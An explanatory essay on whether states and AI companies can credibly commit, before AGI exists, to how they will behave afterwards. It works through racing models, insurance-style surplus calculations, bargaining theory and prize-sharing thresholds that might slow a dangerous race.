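# Credible commitments before AGI about conduct after AGI: racing, military AI and the division of the gains

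## What it means to commit now to conduct after AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The states and companies trying to build it could promise now how they will behave if they build it first. For example, they could promise not to attack the others, or to pay them a share of the proceeds. A small literature in AI policy treats such promises as a way to make the race to AGI less dangerous.

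The simplest case involves two states, as in an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), where the United States and China each have an even chance of pulling so far ahead in AI that they can take almost everything. Each controls 10 units of resources today. Without an agreement, the winner would end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. If they sign terms beforehand that bind whichever of them wins, each would end up with 5,000. When they sign, neither knows whether it will give up or gain about 5,000 units. Once the race is over, the winner knows, and seems to have little reason to sign.

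### Why being first might matter so much

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, an essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), notes that most definitions include human-level performance or better, over a broad range of tasks, with some autonomy. These definitions don't specify how to determine when AGI has arrived, which is a practical problem for anyone writing a contract that depends on it.

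The argument that being first matters starts from the fact that AI research is itself cognitive work. An AI that does it well can help to build a better one, which can help to build a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965 (cited in Tan 2025, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*). During such a period, a small lead in time can become a large lead in capability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months. The second half of that progress takes only about 3 of the 18 months, so a laggard following the same path three months behind the leader will be only halfway when the leader finishes. Gan offers the numbers as an illustration, not as a forecast.

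A large enough lead may become a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term for a position from which one actor can get its way in every sphere of power indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays are quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of only months could be enough, and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

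Many people doubt this, mostly because of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the leader's AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI could not do this reliably. The attacker would need a very complex first strike to work on the first attempt, without a realistic test, against a defender who can use decoys, random movement and alternative delivery systems. The lead may also not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that with present cybersecurity, developers cannot stop a determined state from stealing their models.

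Fearon's argument seems strong when applied to conquest but is much less relevant to money. A nuclear-armed laggard might be safe from invasion and still end up with a tiny fraction of the world's income, which affects what it should ask for.

### Intentions, promises, contracts and credible commitments

Four different things go by the name of "commitment" in discussions of AI, and they give the other side very different amounts of protection.

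A statement of intent only tells others what the speaker plans to do, and anyone who relies on it does so at their own risk. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote that the company will resist the concentration of power in a few hands. He also wrote that it expects to update its positions and will be open about when and why its principles change.

A promise goes further, because the speaker takes on an obligation. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a statement of intention is a promise if it is made in a way that justifies the listener in relying on a commitment. OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within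 two years. The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, and Altman's 2026 principles do not repeat the pledge.

A binding agreement also comes with a legal remedy for breach. Microsoft and OpenAI had such an agreement about AGI, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how it changed. For years their contract provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Press reports in December 2024 revealed that the companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn its early investors about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any announcement of AGI. In April 2026 they dropped the clause. The parties had revised and then scrapped a commitment about the world after AGI before it ever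 took effect, and nobody outside the deal had standing to object.

States can bind themselves even without a treaty. According to the International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), a public declaration creates legal obligations if it shows a will to be bound, uses clear and specific terms, and comes from someone with the authority to make it, such as a head of state. France's 1974 announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere are the standard example. A state may not revoke such a declaration arbitrarily, but whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. One state acquiring AGI would probably count as such a change, which would give that state a legal argument for abandoning its commitments.

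Whether a commitment is credible depends on what the other side believes. Patell and Guest call a commitment credible if adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. Game theorists add that adversaries have reason to believe this if keeping the promise will be rational for the state when the time comes. Legal force is neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility. An informal understanding can be entirely credible if breaking it would hurt the party that gave it, whereas a binding treaty is not credible if the winner can tear it up without consequences.

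### Conduct after AGI and limits on building it

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that it is not legally enforceable. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. These commitments cover how the companies develop and deploy their models, but not how the first company to reach AGI should treat everybody else. The accord also does not limit speed, so in Gan's model it fails to slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

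Other proposals would limit what anyone builds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Patell and Guest set such measures aside. They use "restraint" to mean a policy under which the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if it gained AI that made this easy.

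A commitment about conduct after AGI falls due only once the leader is far ahead. There is little to inspect before then, and afterwards there may be nobody left who can object. A limit on building AGI applies from the day of signing, so each side can look for cheating and respond to it while they are still roughly equal. But a commitment about conduct lets everyone go on building, which probably makes it easier to sign.

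One deal can cover conduct both before and after AGI. Cullen O'Keefe's *Law Following AI 3*, an early statement of the idea of pre-AGI commitments, describes a hypothetical deal in which two leading AI firms agree to split the profits from AGI if both adopt minimum safety measures while developing it.

### What the parties could promise, and to whom

The most basic promise is not to attack or subjugate the loser. In *Law Following AI 3*, O'Keefe suggests that some nations might give up military AI altogether if the states that pursue it offered them security assurances, meaning pledges either not to threaten their survival or to help them if someone else did. If fewer countries built dangerous military systems, a catastrophic accident would be less likely.

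A second kind of promise is about income. OpenAI once capped the returns its investors could earn, and Microsoft's cap was 100 times its initial investment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap as a way to share the benefits with society and to curb the company's own temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that new investors in late 2024 set terms under which their money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business without profit caps. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and the cap was gone before there were any AGI-sized profits for it to limit. The company's nonprofit foundation now holds about a quarter of the stock.

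The winner has to give up more to share control than to share income. It can stop payments whenever it changes its mind, so the loser is much more secure if it has its own computing power and means of defence. Forethought's two-state deal would share control, since each power would control its 5,000 units itself.

Then there is OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and help the leader, which is unusual because it binds the laggard. It would take a racer out of the race at the most dangerous moment. It would also put no obligation on the project that wins, and it leaves OpenAI to judge whether that project is safety-conscious enough to deserve the help. (O'Keefe's list of possible subjects for early deals runs on to space colonisation, the welfare of digital minds and democratic control of AGI.)

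How a promise can be enforced depends on who receives it. Courts can enforce promises between companies, but states have no court or police force above them. Even between companies, an agreement by competitors to split their profits may run into antitrust law, a problem O'Keefe sets aside. A company's promise to the public has no specific recipient who could enforce it. OpenAI's charter declares a fiduciary duty to humanity, but the company negotiated its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and humanity as a whole had no representative in the talks.

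These categories also overlap in practice. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts saw the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by the private firm Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A foreign government that thinks this way will not be much reassured by an American president's promise unless it covers the companies too.

### The strategic case

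O'Keefe's central claim is that two leading nations would turn a negative-sum situation into a positive-sum one if they stopped racing and split the gains. A contest is negative-sum if the struggle itself destroys value, and a deal is positive-sum if it leaves the parties with more in total than they would otherwise have had. The table applies this to Forethought's two states and adds one invented number, a one-in-five chance that haste leads to a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

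| Arrangement | State A can expect | State B can expect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, racing adds no danger (zero-sum) | 5,000.5 | 5,000.5 | 10,001 |
| Winner takes all, racing ruins both one time in five (negative-sum) | 4,000.4 | 4,000.4 | 8,000.8 |
| Even split, no race | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

If racing is dangerous, the split gives each state about 1,000 units more on average, so the deal is positive-sum. If racing is harmless, the split adds nothing to the total, and the states would want it only because they dislike gambling with their future. The dangerous race is "negative-sum" only relative to reaching AGI safely. Compared with the 20 units the two states hold today, it is still an enormous gain on average, which helps explain why people race. The table also assumes that splitting the prize stops the race, which needs an argument.

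The full argument has five premises:

1. Whoever reaches AGI first could take nearly everything.
2. Fear of losing makes the parties hasty, and may provoke one of them to attack another.
3. Guaranteed terms for the loser reduce that fear.
4. While nobody knows who will win, all parties prefer such terms to none.
5. The parties can make the terms hold afterwards.

Some powerful people believe that the winner will take everything. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the signing of the accord, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Fearon may well be right that this is an exaggeration, but a government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose everything will be just as frightened as if it were true. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends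 on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

Tan gives the starkest account of what the fear does. In his model, a catastrophe hits leader and laggard alike, so the harm appears in both payoffs and cancels out when each decides whether to move first. Making the catastrophe worse therefore does not slow anybody down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage and even armed attack if a rival's decisive advantage looks imminent. These are models and informed guesses, since no race to AGI has yet finished.

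A guaranteed share would plausibly reassure a party that fears it is losing the race, and Tan finds that a large enough share for the runner-up removes the pressure to deploy too early. But Gan attributes only 44 to 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing to the contest for the prize, depending on how dangerous development is to begin with. The rest arises because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and sharing the prize does not by itself change that. Willingness to sign also depends on the odds of winning. In Forethought's example, the gain from a deal is largest when the chances are even, and a state confident of winning has much less reason to offer half.

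Even the proponents are cautious about whether the winner would keep its word. One, writing for Forethought, is "more hopeful than not" that a deal between great powers could hold, but grants that a power able to take everything would have a strong motive to defect. Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be difficult if everyone were certain that the United States alone would get the decisive capabilities. They think it becomes more feasible when adversaries are unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, or whether it would use one against them.

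So the premises are linked, because the more completely the winner could dominate, the more the loser needs a guarantee and the less the winner has to fear from breaking it.

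## Why both sides can gain by agreeing before they know who will win

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of its paper on early agreements, describes insurance as a trade between possible outcomes. A homeowner who insures against lightning gives up a little money in the likely outcome where nothing happens and gets a lot in the unlikely outcome where the house burns down, when money matters much more. The homeowner and the insurer can both gain from this trade, but only if they agree to it before they know which outcome will occur.

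Two parties can insure each other directly. In one of Forethought's examples, A will have 100 units of resources and B will have 25, or the other way round, with equal probability. Both are risk-averse, which means that an extra unit matters less to them the more they already have. To model this, the example sets each party's utility, or how much it values what it has, to the square root of its resources. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of 7.5, the same as it would get from 56.25 units for certain. If they agree beforehand to split the total equally, each gets 62.5 units for certain. The total is 125 units either way, so both are better off only because they no longer face the risk.

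### What a deal between two great powers is worth

The deal between the United States and China works the same way with bigger numbers. The winner of the race gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Forethought assumes that both states care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so it measures utility as the base-10 logarithm of resources. Having 1 unit is worth 0 and each tenfold increase adds 1, so having 10,000 units is worth 4.

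At even odds, a state's expected utility from racing is 2, halfway between 0 and 4. Having 100 units for certain has the same utility, so 100 units is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a state values as much as the gamble. Each state should therefore accept any guarantee above 100 units. Satisfying both takes little more than 200 of the 10,000 units, which leaves a surplus of almost 9,800 for them to divide however they like.

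The odds need not be even. If the United States wins with probability p, its certainty equivalent is 10⁴ᵖ and China's is 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The surplus is whatever remains after both have received their minimum:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the laggard would accept | Surplus, as share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
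| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

An even split suits both sides as long as each has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning. Even a leader with a 90 percent chance would accept half, because it would otherwise face a 10 percent chance of losing almost everything.

The laggard's column shows that, with a 10 percent chance of winning, the laggard would accept any deal worth more than 2.5 units, although it has 10 today. A deal that both sides prefer to racing can still leave one of them much worse off than it is now. In this model, a state that puts its chance of winning below one in four would prefer that nobody build AGI, because racing is worth less to it than the 10 units it already has.

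### Why the gain shrinks with time

Forethought also proves that, on average, the surplus can only shrink as the race goes on. The proof uses a property of rational beliefs and the shape of the surplus curve.

Rational people cannot expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. If American officials put their chances of winning at 60 percent today but expected to say 70 percent next month, they should say 70 percent now. Given today's estimate, the average of tomorrow's possible estimates equals today's, or E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

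The surplus curve, meanwhile, is concave. It peaks at even odds and falls more and more steeply towards either end, so a move away from even odds costs more than an equal move towards them gains. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about concave functions, then gives

E[S(pₜ₊₁) | pₜ] ≤ S(pₜ)

Suppose that the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning today and that next month's news is equally likely to move that to 85 or 95 percent. The surplus is now 60.2 percent of the total. It will rise to 74.8 percent if the leader's chance falls to 85 percent, and drop to 36.9 percent if the chance rises to 95 percent. The surplus is therefore as likely to rise as to fall, but on average it will shrink to 55.9 percent.

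A deal signed next month would still divide 10,000 units, but it would insure the parties against less risk, because each piece of news about who is ahead resolves some of the uncertainty about who will win.

The proof assumes that both governments already understand the stakes. A government that thinks AGI is mostly hype sees little need for insurance, and its interest in a deal will grow as it learns more. The best time for a deal may therefore be partway through the race, after leaders have started to take AGI seriously and before either country has pulled away. One reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar point about a more ambitious plan for the United States and China to build a single superintelligence together. Its author likes the idea but doubts that anyone can do much to advance it until the governments take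 the subject more seriously.

### Why the leader may hold out

A shrinking surplus hurts one side more than the other. Forethought finds that if the parties always divide the surplus the same way, such as evenly, the laggard wants to sign early and the leader has a reason to wait.

The same example shows why. If the two states sign today, at 90 percent odds, and split the surplus evenly, the leader gets 6,989 units and the laggard 3,011. If they wait a month, the leader will get either 6,254 or 8,154. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth as much to the leader as a guaranteed 7,141 units, so it gains the equivalent of 152 units by waiting. The laggard will get either 3,746 or 1,846, which is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 2,630, so it loses the equivalent of 381.

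The laggard loses more from waiting than the leader gains, so it can offer the leader a larger share to sign now. If the laggard accepts 250 units less than an even division of the surplus would give it, both sides do better by signing today. The laggard gives up nothing up front, because the concession comes out of future gains that neither side has yet. In theory, then, the leader's advantage affects the terms of the deal but shouldn't delay it.

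Actual leaders may not behave like this. In September 2026, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, President Trump told reporters the United States was ahead of China in AI by at least a year and perhaps two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the country would not be "putting on brakes". The two governments did agree to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November.

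This looks like a leader holding out for better terms, but it is only partial evidence for the model. Trump seems to have been talking about sharing technology now, rather than the proceeds later. A leader who was holding out would also eventually say what terms he would accept, and Trump did not. He may have thought that the United States was going to win. A government that puts its chances at 99 percent would want at least 91 percent of everything, and the laggard might not consider 9 percent or less to be sharing.

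There is also a more general reason to expect delay. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that would both gain from cooperating but prefer different terms. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first, and both are worse off in the meantime. The longer the agreement will last, the more the better terms are worth, so the longer each side is prepared to wait. In Fearon's formula, halving the rate at which the states discount the future doubles the expected delay. An agreement about the world after AGI could bind for as long as states exist, so it is close to the worst case for delay.

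Fearon's historical example is also about the side that is ahead. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive, but he expected the Soviet Union to back down first. The two countries did not reach their first agreement limiting strategic missiles until 1972.

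A deadline can end such a standoff. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. The race to AGI has a deadline too, because once one side has won, it is too late to insure against losing. But nobody knows when that deadline will come, and two governments both waiting for the last moment could easily miss it.

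### If the parties do not mind risk

So far the whole gain has come from risk aversion. A risk-neutral party values a gamble at its average payoff, so if both states are risk-neutral and racing does no damage, the surplus is zero.

The remaining gain from a deal is whatever the race would destroy. In the earlier illustration, racing ruins both states one time in five, so a deal that removes this danger saves 2,000 of the 10,000 units on average. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, racing is worth about 7,200 units to it and about 800 to the laggard. An 80/20 split gives them 8,000 and 2,000, so both still gain. An even split no longer works, because it would leave the leader 2,200 units worse off than racing.

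The next table compares different assumptions. The first row is Forethought's model, and the others are illustrative variations on it.

| Assumption | Surplus at even odds | Surplus at 90% odds | Odds at which an even split suits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 98% | 60% | 8% to 92% |
| Logarithmic utility, but the loser keeps 1,000 of the 10,000 units | 40% | 15% | 27% to 73% |
| Square-root utility | 49% | 18% | 30% to 70% |
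| Risk-neutral, harmless race | None | None | 50% only, with no gain |
| Risk-neutral, 20% chance of ruin | 20% | 20% | 37.5% to 62.5% |

The very large surplus in the first row therefore depends on two strong assumptions: that the states are extremely risk-averse and that the loser ends up with almost nothing. If nuclear weapons let the loser keep a tenth of the total, the surplus at even odds falls by more than half. A deal still makes sense in most rows, but a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would accept an even split only in the first.

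It is hard to say which row describes real governments. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, so few of them would give up a certain half for a fifty-fifty chance of everything. He names Hitler as a possible exception. Fearon's argument seems right for states but is less clear for companies, whose shareholders may own stock in several competing AI firms and so already have a stake in whichever one wins. Forethought points out that for some people's moral goals, the value of resources rises roughly in proportion to the amount. For example, someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may value the ten-thousandth unit of resources as much as the first.

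The timing result also depends on risk aversion. In the last row the surplus is 2,000 units whatever the odds, so news about who is ahead doesn't reduce it. The parties still have a reason to hurry, because the danger builds up while they race. But if the whole gain comes from avoiding a catastrophe, they may not need to share anything to get it. Another reply on the forum makes this objection, arguing that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely. Whether sharing would itself make the race slower or safer depends on how the racers respond to a smaller prize.

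### If the parties disagree about the odds

The calculations above assume that both sides have the same estimate of who will win. Fearon shows how different estimates can prevent two states from reaching a deal that avoids war. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives the winner everything. If both put their chances at 50 percent, war is worth $30 to each, and they can agree on any split that gives each more than $30. If each is sure that it will win, each demands at least $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

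With logarithmic utility, the AGI deal is possible even if both states are very overconfident. If both believe they have a 90 percent chance of winning, each demands 3,981 units, and the total is less than the 10,000 available. If both believe they have a 95 percent chance, they demand about 12,600 units between them, so no deal is possible. The upper figures in the last column of the table above show how confident both sides can be before a deal becomes impossible. For the square-root states the limit is about 70 percent, which two proud governments could easily exceed.

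Governments may also disagree about the danger. A risk-neutral state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent instead of 20 expects a deal to save 200 units instead of 2,000, and may decide that negotiating isn't worth the trouble.

Talking should help, since rational parties with the same information ought to reach the same estimate. Fearon argues that it often fails because each side knows things the other doesn't and has a reason to misrepresent them, since a state that looks stronger gets better terms. In the AI race, a laggard can hint at secret projects, and a leader that wants to prove its lead may have to show its rival how it got there.

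### If the prize cannot be divided, or rank is all that matters

A deal also needs something the parties can split. They can divide income, computing power and territory in space fairly finely, but not military dominance, because if two states have equal military power, neither is dominant.

Fearon thinks that disputes between states are rarely indivisible in this way, because governments can offer money or concessions on other issues. They can also draw lots, as some Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts among families and avoid wars. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if war is a lottery that harms both sides, both would do better with a harmless lottery that has the same odds, even if the prize is indivisible and they enjoy gambling. But the loser of the draw might refuse to accept the result.

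Powell's argument supports only part of the case for an AGI deal. A lottery would preserve what a race would destroy, but each state would still face the same all-or-nothing risk. The insurance gain comes from replacing that gamble with a share, so it exists only for the parts of the prize that the states can divide.

Some states may care less about how much they have than about having more than their rival. If a state cares only about coming first, its gain is always the other side's loss, and an agreement creates no surplus, whatever the odds of winning. Even a catastrophe that ruined both sides equally would matter little to such a state, because neither side would be ahead. This is probably the most serious challenge to the model, because much of the public language about the AI race is about winning it.

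*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) finds that concern about relative gains, meaning who gains more, impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two competitors. Unfortunately, the United States and China are close to the two-state case. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces the concern to the constraints that states face rather than to a fixed taste for being ahead. On this view, China would mind a richer America mainly because America could turn its wealth into weapons. A deal would then make rank matter less if it left both sides able to defend themselves, but not if it shared only income.

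### When there is far more to share

Another argument for sharing is that the total gains may be very large. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) expects AI to expand productive capacity so much that fighting over shares would make little sense. He coined the word "Paretotopia" for a range of outcomes in which every party gains enormously. The word comes from the economics term "Pareto-preferred", which describes a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

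He compares two parties that each hold half of all resources today. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of it, the other ends up much poorer than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party that gets only 10 percent still has 200 times what it started with.

Larger growth also makes it less tempting to grab a bigger share. With logarithmic utility, taking 90 percent of the total is worth almost two and a half times as much as keeping half if growth is 50 percent, but only about 9 percent more if growth is thousandfold. Suppose that a party can either take half for certain or try for 90 percent, and that a failed attempt leaves it where it started. The attempt is then worthwhile with 50 percent growth unless its chance of failure is above 59 percent, while with thousandfold growth an 8 percent chance of failure is enough to make it not worth trying. Since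 grabbing provokes conflict, Drexler concludes that each party does best by aiming for a division that the others will see as reasonably fair.

A later article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, acknowledges a weakness in the mathematics. On a logarithmic scale, doubling an income of $100 million a year is worth exactly as much as doubling one of $100,000, but the article notes that most people would be far more motivated by the second. The logarithm therefore probably understates how little each side gives up by sharing as wealth grows. The article also acknowledges that a desire for power over others remains a problem. It is more optimistic about security, and says defences can be stable even when one side is much richer.

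Drexler's argument depends heavily on the risk that an attempt to take everything will fail. Abundance reduces what a leader loses by sharing, but a leader that already has a decisive advantage can take the rest without much risk. In Forethought's example, going from 10 units to 5,000 raises a state's utility by 2.7, and going from 5,000 to 10,000 adds another 0.3. That second gain is small, but a winner that faces no danger has no selfish reason to give it up. The argument is therefore strongest before anyone has won, while trying to take everything is still risky. It also requires leaders to believe in the abundance, and Drexler acknowledged in 2018 that growth on this scale was outside what serious policymakers would discuss.

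### The veil of ignorance

Agreeing on terms before anyone knows who will benefit is an old idea in political philosophy. John Rawls asked what principles of justice people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that people in this thought experiment know nothing about their own characteristics or social circumstances, so they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves.

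Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about what such people would choose. Harsanyi thought they would maximise their expected utility, and so choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Rawls thought they would make the worst-off position as good as possible. In the two-state example, both rules favour 5,000 units each. But if the states could also choose an arrangement that gave one of them 10,000 units and the other 4,000, without knowing which would get which, Harsanyi's rule would favour that arrangement, assuming logarithmic utility, while Rawls's would still favour the even split.

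Forethought suggests that deals made before an intelligence explosion could have some of the fairness of choices made behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows what position they will hold. The more evenly uncertainty is spread among the parties, the closer the terms should come to what is best for everybody. Once the parties know where they stand, the terms will mostly reflect their power to threaten each other.

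The analogy with the veil of ignorance holds only in part, as Forethought acknowledges. The United States and China know who they are, what they own and roughly who is ahead. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, it can insist on at least 40 percent of everything, while the laggard can insist on almost nothing. A real veil would hide this difference. Philosophers also dispute whether people behind the veil should assume that they have an equal chance of being anyone. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman 2025) examines a recent defence of a form of utilitarianism that depends on a version of this assumption. Two governments would instead have to estimate their odds, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own.

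The veil also covers only the parties to the deal, whereas Rawls's covers everyone. Two great powers could divide the future between themselves and leave nothing for the other countries, which hold most of the world's people. Those countries would also be uncertain about who was going to win, but they would not have been asked to join the deal.

Rawls's veil of ignorance never lifts, because it is part of a thought experiment, but the uncertainty about who will win the AGI race will end when somebody wins. A term that was good insurance when the winner signed will then look like a loss of 5,000 units.

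## How sharing the prize changes the incentive to race

A deal that both sides would sign may not slow the race. In Forethought's example, each state would accept any guarantee above 100 of the 10,000 units, but a state guaranteed 101 would still badly want to come first. To work out how much the loser must get before either side slows down, we need a model in which the racers choose their own speed.

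The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a skill level and chooses how safe to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is "enmity", the gap between winning and losing.

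Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard prefers to overtake if es is greater than Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e

If the leader has a lead of 0.2 and the loser gets nothing (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. If the loser gets four fifths as much, the leader can maintain complete safety. But enmity (e) covers more than money, so a government that cannot bear its rival winning has a high e whatever the rival promises to pay.

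One way to narrow the gap is a windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of any extreme profits. Bova and colleagues (2021) added one to a race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their model, firms gain from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and they join more often when the race is more dangerous. They also rarely want to leave after learning how capable their rivals are. This is more encouraging than the insurance argument, in which a party that learns it is far ahead loses interest in the deal.

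### How large the loser's share must be

Tan models the moment of deployment. Two equal, risk-neutral players are close to having AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it now or let the other go first. The decision depends on five quantities:

- V, the value of AGI if it is safe, which tends to grow as the technology improves
- I, the cost of deploying it
- π, the probability that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research
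- D, the loss that each player suffers if it is not safe
- S, the prize share, which goes to the player that did not deploy first

The leader pays the cost of deployment and keeps the rest of the prize. The follower pays nothing and receives the prize share. Their expected payoffs are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D. A player wants to go first when L is greater than F, and subtracting one from the other removes the catastrophe altogether. What remains is (1 − 2S)πV − I, so the players race to deploy once V reaches

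I / ((1 − 2S)π)

A planner who cared about both players would add their payoffs instead of comparing them. The transfer from winner to loser then drops out, the catastrophe counts twice, and deployment is worthwhile only when V reaches

(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

Setting the two thresholds equal gives the critical prize share, at which the racers wait as long as the planner would:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

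Suppose that deployment costs 1, that AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that each player would lose 20 in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the players deploy once AGI is worth 1.25, whereas the planner would wait until it was worth 11.25. The critical share is 0.44. If each player would lose only 2, the planner's threshold falls to 2.25 and the critical share to 0.22. The race threshold stays at 1.25 because it doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

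| Loser's share of the prize | Value of AGI at which the players deploy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1.56 |
| 20% | 2.08 |
| 30% | 3.13 |
| 40% | 6.25 |
| 44.4% | 11.25 |
| 50% | No threshold |

Sharing a fifth of the prize barely moves the threshold, and most of the effect comes as the share approaches one half. The critical share also gets closer to one half as the catastrophe gets worse, but never reaches it. At exactly half, each player would rather let the other pay for deployment, so AGI might arrive later than the planner would like. Tan sees some overshooting as a useful margin of safety, because nobody knows π or D and a delay does less harm than a catastrophe.

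Risk-averse racers might respond to a much smaller share. With the logarithmic utility in Forethought's example, the utility gap between getting 10,000 units and getting 1 is 4, while the gap between 9,000 and 1,000 is 0.95. Promising the loser 10 percent therefore removes about three quarters of the incentive to come first, compared with one fifth for risk-neutral racers.

The result also depends on what each player expects the other to do. When AGI is worth 5 in the main example, deploying it is worth −1 to the leader and −4 to the follower. A player who thinks the other is about to deploy would therefore rather lead. But if neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −1, so a player who is sure that its rival will wait should wait too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. Without that assumption, the catastrophe does not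 cancel out.

### Doubtful payment, unequal players and new entrants

The formula assumes that the winner shares the prize as promised. If both players think a winner would keep the promise with probability q, the expected share falls to qS. In the main example, even a promise of half the prize then works only if q is at least 89 percent. With the milder catastrophe, 44 percent is enough, so credibility matters more when the danger is greater.

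Tan suggests combining the share, which makes losing the race less bad, with a financial penalty for deploying unsafe AGI, which makes haste more expensive. The leader would put up the money for the penalty beforehand. A penalty on its own would have to be twice the loss that a catastrophe causes each player, or 40 in the main example, and no company or state could put up that much for a global catastrophe. With a 30 percent share, a penalty of 13 would raise the threshold to the planner's level.

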